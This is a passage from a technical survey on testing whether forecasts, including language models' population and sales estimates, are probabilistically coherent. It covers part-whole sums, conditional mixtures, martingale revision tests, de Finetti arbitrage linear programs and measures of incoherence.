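In the closest experiment, reported in *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for the populations of 30 census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and of the 89 block groups, or smaller census areas, that make up those tracts. They asked about one area at a time. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the sum of the block-group estimates differed from the model's own tract estimate by a median of 12.0% and 12.6%, respectively. Because answers also varied between runs, Shah and colleagues simulated perfectly coherent models with the same amount of variation, and found differences of only 4.8% to 6.4%. All nine combinations of model and reasoning effort they tested had larger differences than this variation could explain. More reasoning made GPT-6.1 Sol's answers more repeatable but not more coherent.

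A larger experiment, with an analysis planned in advance, covered 300 tracts and 964 block groups and found a clear pattern. The table gives the median difference between the sum of the block groups' estimates and the model's estimate for their tract.

| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
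| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

When a tract has only one block group, the two are the same place, yet the models gave a lower figure when the question called it a block group. The prompts asked only for a "best numeric estimate", without specifying a mean or a median. Medians need not add up, which could in principle justify some of the other discrepancies, but it can't justify this one, because the median for a place's population can't depend on the place's label.

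Shah and colleagues explain the pattern by shrinkage, in which a model's estimate for an area moves toward a typical size for that kind of area when the estimate is uncertain. If every block group gets a similar number, the sum grows with the number of block groups while the estimate for the tract doesn't. Simple regressions that estimated one area at a time produced the same pattern, with median misses of 12.3% to 16.8% when their inputs included at least land area.

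I doubt the claim that every discrepancy is the model's own error, because shrinkage is a sensible response to uncertainty. Coherence applies to forecasts based on the same information, but the question about a block group did not include the number of block groups in its tract, so the model had different information for the part and for the whole. When Shah and colleagues added that number to the prompt, the median miss fell from 12.0% to 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna, but rose from 15.3% to 19.8% for GPT-5.4. Missing information seems to explain some of the incoherence, but not all.

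When asked about a tract and all its block groups in one prompt, the models almost always gave numbers that added up. They typically chose a total and divided it, often in proportion to land area, so asking for the whole and the parts together mainly shows that a model can divide. The block-group estimates also became less accurate in four of the five settings tested this way.

Across the nine settings, larger discrepancies tended to accompany less accurate tract estimates, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For a single tract, however, the discrepancy is weak evidence of how accurate the estimate is. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate for one tract in the Chicago Lawn area agreed with the sum of its block group estimates to within 4.2%, but both were about 40% too low. Grok 4.7's estimate for the same tract was within 4% of the census figure, although its block group estimates summed to 24% less.

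These were single estimates of existing populations. No published experiment seems to have compared a language model's forecast distribution for a future total with its distributions for the parts. The manager could run one with the sales model by asking for forecasts for North, South and the whole firm in separate sessions. Each session should include the same sales history and list of regions, so that different information can't explain a discrepancy.

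## Conditional forecasts and revisions over time

A forecaster can divide the future into cases of which only one will happen, such as a recession or no recession. The overall forecast must then be the average of the forecasts for each case, weighted by the cases' probabilities. The same rule limits how a forecast may change over time, because each possible piece of news is one such case.

### Mixing conditional forecasts

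Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of a recession next year. It expects growth to average −1% if there is a recession and 3% if there isn't. If F₁ is its forecast distribution for growth given a recession and F₂ its distribution given no recession, the overall distribution must be

F(x) = 0.3 × F₁(x) + 0.7 × F₂(x) for every x.

Statisticians call this a mixture. The table assumes that both conditional forecasts are normal with a standard deviation of 1.

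| | Recession | No recession | Weighted average | Correct overall figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Probability of growth below 0 | 84% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| Median | −1 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |

An overall mean or probability is the weighted average of the conditional ones, but an overall median generally isn't. Nearly all the recession outcomes lie below 2.4, and they account for 30% of the probability, so only about another 20% has to come from the non-recession outcomes to reach the median. A tester who has only conditional medians can still require the overall median to lie between them, and the same holds for any other quantile.

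The overall variance is the average of the conditional variances plus the variance of the conditional means, which here is 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 4² = 4.36. The second term is 3.36, so the overall standard deviation must be at least 1.83 even if the model is certain about growth within each case. A forecast standard deviation of 1.5 would contradict the two means and the recession probability.

The pattern of violations can suggest a cause. If the model gives an overall mean of 2.2, the conditional means imply a recession probability of 20%, not 30%. If its overall probability of growth below zero is 17%, which also implies 20%, the model probably used a lower recession probability when it answered the overall questions. If the two figures imply different recession probabilities, changing that probability alone cannot fix both.

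The rule can fail when the condition is a decision. Suppose next year's market is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without a second warehouse, a firm would sell $120 million in a strong market and $80 million in a weak one. The warehouse would add $10 million in a strong market and nothing in a weak one, and the firm will lease it only if the market is strong. Mean sales are therefore $105 million, the average of $130 million and $80 million. But a model may read "if the firm leases" as "if we made the firm lease, whatever the market". It would then correctly forecast $105 million with the lease and $100 million without it, which average only $102.5 million. To check coherence, the tester should ask for sales "given that the firm turns out to have leased". A manager deciding whether to lease needs the forecasts of $105 million and $100 million instead.

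### Why revisions should not be predictable

Suppose official figures will show in three months whether a recession has begun, and that the model expects to learn nothing else by then. Its mean will either rise from 1.8 to 3, with a probability of 70%, or fall to −1, with a probability of 30%. The expected later mean is 1.8, the same as today's. In general,

today's mean = the expected value of the later mean,

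which mathematicians call the martingale property. If the model expected its mean to be 2.0 in three months, it would already have a reason to raise today's mean to 2.0.

Upward and downward revisions still need not be equally likely. In the example, the mean has a 70% chance of rising by 1.2 and a 30% chance of falling by 2.8, so the expected change is zero. The property doesn't apply to medians. The median is 2.4 today, but the expected later median is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.8, so a coherent forecaster can expect its median to fall. The tester should therefore track means or the probabilities of exceeding fixed thresholds.

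The size of revisions has a rule of its own, the law of total variance:

today's variance = expected later variance + variance of the revision to the mean.

If a model's forecast of growth has a standard deviation of 1.0 today and the model predicts that its variance will be 0.64 in three months, the revision to its mean must have a variance of 1.0 − 0.64 = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. A tester can check this in one sitting by asking the model how uncertain it will be in three months and how far its mean will typically move. If the model predicts a typical move of only 0.2, its answers conflict. The 0.64 must be an average of the possible later variances, because squaring an average standard deviation gives too small a number whenever the later uncertainty could vary.

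### Correlated revisions

The martingale property also lets a tester study revisions that a forecaster has actually made. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls forecasts weakly efficient if revisions and errors are uncorrelated with past revisions. The tester can check the condition on revisions before the outcome is known by collecting successive forecasts of the same event, such as inflation in a given year, and measuring the correlation between each revision and the one before. If an increase of 0.4 points is typically followed by another of 0.2, the forecaster should have raised the forecast by 0.6 at once.

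Nordhaus applied such tests to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 of the 51 tests showed a positive correlation. According to *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions*, economists usually take a positive correlation as a sign that forecasters smooth their revisions, and a negative one as a sign that they overreact and then correct themselves.

With a language model, a negative correlation may come from noise instead. An answer that happens to be too high makes the revision leading to it too high and the next revision too low. Suppose genuine revisions are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 2, and each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The measured correlation will then be about −0.17. Averaging ten runs on each date would bring it to about −0.02.

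Most events have too few forecasts to be tested separately. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* examines UK inflation forecasts for seven events, typically with 23 monthly forecasts each. Clements (1997) shows in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* that pooling events can make the test more powerful.

### Forecasts at several horizons

A forecaster knows less about the distant future, so its long-range forecasts should stay closer to the long-run average and vary less from one period to the next. Patton and Timmermann (2011) turn this idea into several tests in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*. For a forecaster that reports means, the variance of the forecasts must not rise as the horizon gets longer. The average squared revision between an early forecast and the final one must not fall as the early forecast's horizon gets longer.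 The variance of any earlier revision can be at most twice its covariance with the final forecast. These tests use the final forecast in place of the outcome, because a coherent forecaster's earlier means are also its best predictions of its final mean.

The covariance test is good at detecting random noise, which makes revisions larger without making them better at predicting the final forecast. In simulations with 100 periods and equally noisy forecasts at each horizon, this test detected the noise roughly 70% to 99% of the time, while the other bounds seldom did. When the noise grew with the horizon, the test for rising variance also detected it, 45% of the time with four horizons and every time with eight.

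Patton and Timmermann then tested the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts over 79 quarters from 1981 to 2000, at horizons of up to five quarters. They found significant violations for economic growth and two measures of inflation. Forecasts of one of these measures, the GDP deflator, varied more at longer horizons, whereas coherent forecasts should vary less.

This may not mean that the Fed's economists contradicted themselves. Central banks often assume a particular path for interest rates when they forecast, and Patton and Timmermann cite a warning that this can make the forecasts fail standard tests. Such forecasts are conditional, and only the mixture over all possible paths has to satisfy the martingale property. A change in the economy can also look like incoherence if the tests compare different years at different horizons. Using the same target dates at every horizon avoids this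 problem.

The tests can sometimes detect a bad model of the world before any outcomes are known. In one of Patton and Timmermann's examples, a series depends mostly on its value two periods earlier, but the forecaster looks only at the latest value and assumes that half of any departure from the average disappears each period. The average squared revision from the two-period-ahead forecast to the one-period-ahead forecast is 19% of the series' variance. The average squared revision from the three-period-ahead forecast to the one-period-ahead forecast is only 16%, when it should be at least as large. But a forecaster that perfectly predicted an artificial series unrelated to the real one would pass.

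### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) test whether forecasts move too much or too little given what the forecaster has learned. For a yes/no event with probability p, they define uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If a forecaster updates coherently, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

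The probability that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, as the rule requires.

The same test applies to a numerical forecast's probability of exceeding any threshold, such as $109 million in sales. Adding up the movement and the uncertainty over all the forecast's bins tests them together. For a forecast that reports only a mean, the rule becomes the law of total variance applied step by step, so the squared revisions to the mean must add up, on average, to the fall in variance.

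Augenblick and Rabin prove that without the variances, no sequence of means is suspicious, however much it swings, because a tiny chance of an enormous outcome could justify it. Knowing the range of possible values helps only a little. If sales must lie between 0 and $200 million and the mean is $102 million, the expected sum of squared revisions can be as high as 98 × 102 = 9,996. If the model also gives a standard deviation of $14 million, the limit falls to 14² = 196.

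Augenblick and Rabin's data cover only yes/no events. In one dataset, 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events. Movement in these probabilities exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20% with the final step to the known outcome included, and by 32% without it. A tester working before the outcome is known would have to leave that step out. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. An algorithm that gave the chances of winning during baseball games moved its probabilities about 7% too little, and prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much.

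In simulations, this test was better than tests of correlated revisions at detecting forecasters who consistently gave evidence too much or too little weight. With 100 sequences of forecasts from forecasters who overweighted evidence by a factor of 1.2, it detected the error 62% of the time, against 14% for the best correlation test. With ten sequences, it detected the error only 10% of the time. Correlation tests may do better if a forecaster overreacts and soon corrects itself.

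Averaging across revisions can hide errors in opposite directions. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people revise their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence, so a tester should look at minor and major news separately. A forecaster that ignores all news and never becomes more certain also passes the test, since both its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are zero.

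Noise in a model's answers always adds to the measured movement of its forecasts. If the revisions should have a standard deviation of 0.6 but the answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected squared revision is 0.36 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.54, an apparent excess of 50%. Averaging nine runs on each date would reduce the excess to about 6%.

### Experiments on language models

Most experiments on language models and the martingale property have used a different kind of sequence, in which the model generates the new data itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a list of random observations and had them continue it. Suppose a model is given 50 results of a biased coin and assigns a 30% probability to heads on the next toss. If it generates the next 25 results itself, they add no information about the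 coin, so its probability of heads on the following toss should still average 30% over many such continuations. Falck and colleagues compared the models' continuations with those of a standard statistical model that updates correctly.

With 0/1 data and continuations of 25 results, most models stayed within the expected range, although GPT-4 often didn't. Violations were more frequent with continuations of 100. The only experiment on continuous quantities used 100 draws from a normal distribution and continuations of 50. In it, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed in a task written in words about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

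These models are now old, and their failures have a narrower meaning than a contradiction between two sales forecasts. A model that writes one value after another automatically defines a single joint distribution for the whole list. The violations show that this distribution doesn't treat the observations as interchangeable, as it should when they are draws from one fixed process. Long continuations also give a model more chances to go wrong. If the chance were 1% at each step, the model would go wrong at least once in 100 steps 63% of the time. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers.

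Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked at ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same question repeatedly with the earlier answers still in view. They read the probability of each option directly from the model rather than estimating it from samples. In an example with Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

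Their drift measure compares the model's probabilities for its next answer with its average probabilities for an answer several steps later, starting from the same history. It adds up the absolute differences across the options, then averages over steps, histories and questions. If the model gives two options 60% and 40% for the next answer but averages 45% and 55% for the tenth, the drift between those steps is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30.

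Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. In one, they sampled a few answers from the model by asking the question normally, then put these "seed" answers in the prompt. In the other, they trained the model with a "self-consistency loss", which penalises differences between its probabilities at an earlier step and at a later one. The later probabilities are held fixed, so training moves the early answers toward the late ones. Training reduced drift for both models on all three sets of questions, and adding seeds to the trained models reduced it further.

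Stable answers were not always more accurate or better calibrated. On the CommonsenseQA question set, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long unseeded sequence. With five seeds, accuracy returned to 78%. The effect on calibration was mixed. The average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.107 with direct questions to 0.067 after training with five seeds. On science questions from AI2-ARC, the gap rose from 0.125 to 0.194 after training with one seed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift does not guarantee calibration.

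Neither experiment gave a model real news and recorded how it revised a numerical forecast. The manager could run this test by asking the sales model for a mean and standard deviation each month as new figures come in.

### Separating news from other changes

A single revision almost never shows incoherence, because the rules concern averages. If the model raises its sales forecast by $20 million in a month, the news may have justified it. A jump from 5% to 100% is a rare exception, because a coherent forecaster who starts at 5% can make it at most one time in twenty. Otherwise the tester needs many revisions. If revisions are independent and normally distributed, it takes about 200 to measure movement with a standard error of 10%, so an excess of 20% would be only two standard errors from zero. Fifty forecasts that all change after the same interest-rate cut provide much less evidence than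 fifty independent revisions.

The tester also has to make sure that news caused the revision. Suppose the model's mean for next year's sales is $102 million in March and $108 million in April, but the April forecast came from a new version of the model. The tester can give the new version March's information again. If its mean is then $106 million, the change of version accounts for $4 million of the increase and April's news for only $2 million. This division is uncertain if the new version's training data run past March, since they may include some of April's news. The tester can measure the effect of a changed prompt in the same way, without the uncertainty about training data. It is better to keep the version, prompt and settings fixed and change only the dated information. If the provider withdraws the old version, the tester should start a new sequence and leave the revision between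 the two versions out of the test.

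## Combining all violations into one score

A set of answers can be incoherent even when every pair of them is compatible. For example, the sales model's 25% quantile of $93 million and 75% quantile of $109 million imply at least a 50% chance of sales between $90 million and $110 million, which contradicts its answer of 45%, but any two of these three answers are compatible. With dozens of answers, a tester can't list every rule that some group of them might break, but a single calculation can test all the answers together.

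### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti treated a forecast as a price. As *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) explains, someone who names a fair price P(X) for an uncertain quantity X must accept any bet with a gain of c × (X − P(X)), where an opponent chooses c and can take either side by making it positive or negative. If X is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the fair price is the event's probability. If X is next year's sales, the fair price is the mean of the sales forecast.

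According to de Finetti's theorem, a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets priced at those probabilities makes a profit in every possible outcome. Coherence rules out such a profit because, if a single distribution fits all the answers, every bet has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made a profit in every outcome would have a positive expected gain.

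For the other half, we can treat each set of answers as a point in space, with one coordinate per answer. A forecaster who knew the outcome would answer 0 or 1 to every question, so each possible outcome gives one point. The coherent points are the weighted averages of these outcome points, and they form a solid shape with flat sides. If a point lies outside the shape, a flat surface can separate it from the shape, and the direction that surface faces gives the stakes of a winning combination.

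This second half makes the test exhaustive. If a search over all combinations of bets finds no sure profit, some distribution fits every answer, so no other test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. A list of ten rules gives no such guarantee, since the answers might break a rule that isn't on the list. Finance relies on the same mathematics. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) presents de Finetti's theorem and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing as one result, applied to beliefs and to prices respectively.

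### Building the linear program

The tester first cuts the number line at every value that appears in the answers. For the three answers about sales, the cuts are at 90, 93, 109 and 110, which leaves five pieces. No question distinguishes between two values in the same piece, so each piece counts as one possible outcome. The tester then writes each answer as the probability of a group of pieces. For example, a 75% quantile of 109 becomes a 75% probability of "at most 109".

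| Event | Stated probability | Up to 90 | 90 to 93 | 93 to 109 | 109 to 110 | Above 110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 93 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At most 109 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 to 110 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A bettor now chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to bet on it and negative to bet against it. Let pᵢ be the stated probability and Mᵢⱼ the 1 or 0 in row i for outcome j. The arbitrage profit is the largest gain that the bettor can guarantee:

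profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software can solve, and Andrews and Sarkar used it in their experiment on stock returns. The total stake needs a cap, because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) uses an uncapped program whose best value is either zero or unlimited. For the same reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book (a set of bets with a sure profit) only as a yes/no diagnostic.

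In the example, the bettor stakes one third each on "at most 93", on "90 to 110" and against "at most 109". At these prices, the bettor starts with (0.75 − 0.25 − 0.45)/3 = 0.0167. Whenever sales are at most 109, at least one of the first two bets pays out and covers the third. The bettor therefore keeps at least 0.0167 in every outcome.

The same number has a second meaning, known as the dual of the program. It is the largest single adjustment needed to make the answers coherent, when the tester chooses the adjustments to keep that largest one as small as possible:

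profit = min over π of [max over i of |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ|],

where π is a probability distribution over the pieces. Moving each answer by 1.67 percentage points, to 26.7%, 73.3% and 46.7%, makes the three agree, and no smaller limit on the adjustments would do.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof that the two numbers are equal. The bettor's worst-case result is the same over single outcomes as over distributions of outcomes, because an average is never below the lowest value in it. A minimax theorem then shows that choosing the distribution before the bets doesn't change the result. Once the distribution is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the answer that differs most from it, and gains that difference.

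The stakes also help to locate a violation. The answers with nonzero stakes are inconsistent as a group, regardless of the rest, so a tester with 200 answers may need to reread only three.

### A case solved by hand

Suppose a model gives a 75% quantile of 50 and, in a separate session, a 40% chance of exceeding 50. The only cut is at 50, so there are two outcomes. The prices are 0.75 for "at most 50" and 0.40 for "above 50", although exactly one of the two must happen. They add up to 1.15, so the bettor should bet against both. With stakes of s and t against them, where s + t = 1, the bettor gains

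0.40t − 0.25s if the value is at most 50, and 0.75s − 0.60t if it is above 50.

Shifting stake from one bet to the other raises one gain and lowers the other, so the guaranteed gain is highest when the two gains are equal. That happens at s = t = 0.5, where the guaranteed gain is 0.20 − 0.125 = 0.075. The dual gives the same answer, because the two probabilities must fall by 15 points in total and the largest adjustment is smallest when each falls by 7.5.

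A tester can compute the arbitrage profit by hand when every answer about a single quantity is a quantile or a threshold probability. The tester converts each answer into a value of F, finds the largest drop in F as x rises (or the largest disagreement at one x) and halves it. In the crossed forecast of a stock's opening price, with a median of 105 and a 90% quantile of 100, F drops from 0.90 at 100 to 0.50 at 105, so the arbitrage profit is 0.20.

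For counts, a quantile only sets limits on probabilities. If the 75% quantile is 12, the probability of "at most 12" is at least 0.75 and the probability of "below 12" is at most 0.75. The tester therefore treats 12 as a separate piece of the range, and the only bets allowed at a price of 0.75 are against "at most 12" and on "below 12".

### Means and units

The program treats a stated mean as the price of a bet that pays the value of the quantity. The bettor's gain then varies linearly within each piece, so the program needs to check only the two ends of each piece.

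The sales model's five quantiles (5%: 82; 25%: 93; 50%: 100; 75%: 109; 95%: 128) require a mean of at least 92.85, so a bettor can make a sure profit if the model states a mean of 90. The bettor buys a claim to next year's sales for $90 million and sells bets that pay $82 million if sales exceed $82 million, another $11 million if they exceed $93 million, another $7 million if they exceed $100 million, another $9 million if they exceed $109 million, and another $19 million if they exceed $128 million. The bets bring in $92.85 million, and the bettor never owes more than the sales are worth. If sales are $105 million, for example, the bettor owes $100 million. The guaranteed profit is $2.85 million.

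This works because sales cannot be negative. If they also have no maximum, no combination of bets can exploit a mean that is too high, since the bettor would have to sell a bet that pays the sales figure and could owe any amount. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) defines its measures only for bounded quantities. Means that should add up but don't can be exploited even without a maximum, for example by buying a bet that pays the firm's total sales and selling bets that pay the sales of North and South. The payouts cancel however large the sales are.

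Suppose the model's mean sales forecasts are 55 for North, 50 for South and 100 for the firm. With a third of the stake on each, the bettor makes 5/3 = 1.67 per unit staked. If the model gives the same forecasts in thousands of dollars instead of millions, the profit per unit staked becomes 1,667. The tester can remove this dependence on the unit of measurement by dividing each mean and its quantity by a spread. If past sales had a standard deviation of 14 for the firm and 10 for each region, the score is 5/(14 + 10 + 10) = 0.147 in any unit. To make the forecasts coherent, each mean would have to move by 0.147 of its own standard deviation, which is 2.1 for the firm and 1.5 for each region.

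The spread could also be the full range of possible values. This fits well with probabilities, because an event's value ranges from 0 to 1 and its stake stays the same. But the score would depend on the assumed limits, and making every range five times as wide would cut the score to a fifth. The model's own prediction interval is a worse choice, because the model could lower its score by giving wider intervals. It is safer to fix the spread from past data before asking any questions.

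Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing by the most that one side could lose, which doesn't depend on the unit either. However, when the answer is already certain, this measure gives small and large errors the same score. If exactly 12 nations have joined a treaty, stated means of 12.1 and 40 both get the maximum score of 1, because in each case the forecaster loses everything it has put at risk.

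### Several quantities

With several quantities, an outcome is a combination of one piece from each. For North, South and the firm, the tester also deletes impossible combinations, such as at most 50 in each region but more than 110 in total. The number of combinations grows fast, and six pieces for each of 12 months give 6¹², or about 2.2 billion.

De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, explain why large cases can still be manageable. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But if any distribution fits m answers, some distribution fits them while giving positive probability to at most m + 1 outcomes. Column generation uses this fact. The software starts with a few outcomes, finds the best bets against them and looks for another outcome in which those bets do worse. It adds that outcome and repeats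 until it finds no more. Such methods have solved problems with thousands of probabilities.

Letting the bettor use only a few answers at a time takes less computation. Dragonevskiy shows that the resulting score never exceeds the full score and never falls as the groups get larger. The three answers about sales score zero in pairs and 0.0167 as a group of three.

Conditional forecasts fit into the program as bets that return the stake if the condition fails, so the program can miss contradictions between them. Suppose a model forecasts that, in a recession, growth has a 70% chance of being below zero and a 70% chance of being zero or more, and nobody asks how likely a recession is. No bet wins for certain, because there may be no recession. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) describes a stricter test, which requires every subset of the conditional answers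 to pass separately. In effect, the tester assumes that a recession happens and checks the two answers again.

### What the cuts can miss

Because the program cuts the line only at values in the answers, it can pass two forecasts that plainly differ. In the unit check, the dollar forecast converted to a median of €90 million, but Model B gave €97 million when asked in euros, and its other quantiles were higher too. Yet if the tester merges both lists, F never falls as sales rise, so the arbitrage profit is zero. A distribution fits both lists if it gives no probability to sales between €90 million and €97 million, or between the two values for each of the other four quantiles.

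Nobody would expect sales to avoid those ranges. The tester can expose the conflict by asking about the same threshold in both sessions. If the dollar forecast spreads its probability evenly between its median and its 75% quantile, it implies a probability of about 72% that sales will be at most €97 million, while Model B gives 50%. Those two answers would allow a profit of 0.11.

Simplifying the pieces can cause the opposite mistake, making a coherent forecast fail the check. Suppose the tester replaces each piece with its midpoint and assumes that sales lie between 0 and $200 million. The five quantiles would then seem to require a mean of exactly $101.7 million, so the stated mean of $102 million would fail, although any mean from $92.85 million to $110.55 million is coherent.

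### Choosing a measure

Even the size of an arbitrage profit depends on a convention, because the tester has to decide what to divide it by. Betting one unit against each answer in the hand-solved case guarantees 0.15. Schervish and colleagues compare several divisors, which give these scores:

| Divisor | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total stake | 0.15/2 | 0.075 |
| Largest single stake | 0.15/1 | 0.150 |
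| Most the forecaster could lose, added over the bets | 0.15/1.15 | 0.130 |
| Most the bettor could lose, added over the bets | 0.15/0.85 | 0.176 |

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses another scale, the share of initial wealth that a bettor can extract for certain when a forecast differs from its own expected later version. That share is D/(1 + D), where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give the same event.

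Dividing by the total stake is best for detecting whether anything is wrong, but the result reflects only the worst violation. A second, unrelated contradiction of the same size leaves the score at 0.075. De Bona and Finger show that if each stake is capped separately at 1, the profit equals the smallest possible sum of the adjustments, which would be 0.30 for the two contradictions together. The total-stake score also shrinks when more answers share a gap. If the probabilities of two bins add up to 115%, each has to move by 7.5 points, but with 15 bins, each may have to move by only one point. Scores for two models are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

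Paleka and colleagues measure the guaranteed improvement in a forecaster's score instead. This follows a second argument of de Finetti's, based on squared error, which leads to the same definition of coherence as the betting argument. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, give conditions under which other proper scoring rules can replace squared error. Paleka and colleagues use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. They look for the coherent answers that beat the original ones by the largest amount in the worst case. If a model gives the same event probabilities of a and b in two sessions, the improvement is

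−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

In the hand-solved case, a = 0.25 and b = 0.40, the logarithmic measure is 0.026, and the best coherent replacement for both answers is 32%. Answers of 1% and 16% also differ by 15 points, but the measure rises to 0.099. The arbitrage profit is 0.075 in both cases. The logarithmic measure is therefore more useful for rare events, where a change from 1% to 16% could completely change a decision. Its values also share a unit, so a tester can add them across different kinds of check. For a numerical forecast, the tester must first convert the quantiles into probabilities.

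Their other measure treats each answer as the share of n simulated worlds in which the event happens, and expresses the violation in standard deviations. With 100 simulated worlds, the gap between 25% and 40% is 2.3 standard deviations. This helps to judge whether a violation is larger than expected from noise of that size.

None of these scores measures the disagreement in money. To do that, the tester can match the quantiles from two sessions and average the gaps. Model B's five quantiles differ from the converted dollar forecast by €7.4 million on average, and Model A's, which were all too high by a factor of 1.23, differ by €21.6 million. The arbitrage profits are 0 and 0.25, respectively. The manager can easily compare a distance in euros with the cost of a lease, but it doesn't help much in comparing errors in sales with errors in temperature.

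A count of failed checks is the easiest result to explain, and one large violation can't dominate it. It is most useful for showing which kinds of question produce violations. But the total depends heavily on which checks the tester runs. For example, when the top quantile in a list of 23 is below all the others, the forecast fails one check if the tester compares only neighbours, but 22 if the tester compares every pair.

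These measures do not estimate miscalibration, because calibrated answers can still conflict. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the extreme example of a forecaster that always correctly answers 0% or 100% when asked whether an event will happen, but answers 50% when asked whether it will not. If the event happens half the time, both series of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet every pair is incoherent.

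### Representation theorems as tests

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that representation theorems, including de Finetti's, are well suited to testing AI systems. A representation theorem states that behaviour obeys certain rules exactly when some objective, such as a probability distribution or a utility function, could explain it. By Afriat's theorem, a shopper's choices at different prices satisfy a consistency condition exactly when those choices could maximise some utility function. A theorem by Echenique and Saito covers investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events, so it tests beliefs and preferences together.

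Most studies of rationality in language models test selected rules. Andrews recommends representation theorems, arguing that they cover everything a given standard of rationality implies for the data collected. The tester can generate the questions and needs no outcomes, human ratings or prior view of the right distribution. In each of the three cases, Andrews also gives a measure of how far the behaviour departs from the standard. Developers could use this measure in training.

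Andrews advises testers to give the model the same role throughout a batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. Testers should also ask the same question in several wordings and count any contradictions between the answers. A second model could search for questions that produce larger violations.

Andrews acknowledges that coherence doesn't restrict which distribution explains the answers, so answers based on a bad distribution can pass the tests. Andrews therefore proposes the tests as a complement to calibration and other kinds of evaluation.

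## Running the tests on a language model

Andrews and Sarkar ran the only large experiment that tests coherence on a continuous quantity. They asked 15 language models about stock returns, collected 365,100 answers, and scored them with the linear program for arbitrage profit.

### The stock-return experiment

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days at random from late 2025 and two stocks for each, which gave 100 stock-days. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns with their dates but left out its name. All returns were in units of the stock's standard deviation over those 60 days. The next day's return could fall into one of four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1. In separate sessions, the model gave a probability for each of the 14 events these bins can form.

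Most of the answers (345,500) came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. OpenAI had released it shortly before the sample period, so its training data could not include the returns. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, so an average set of answers needed a correction of up to 0.21 percentage points per answer. On 48 of the 100 stock-days the profit was at least 0.001, far more than rounding can produce, and on six it was at least 0.01.

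In one of the worst cases, the model gave a 40.00% chance of a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% between 0 and 1, and 81.67% between −1 and 1. The probabilities for the two narrow ranges add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the probability for the wide one. A bettor who stakes a third on each narrow range and a third against the wide one gains 0.0111 whatever the return is.

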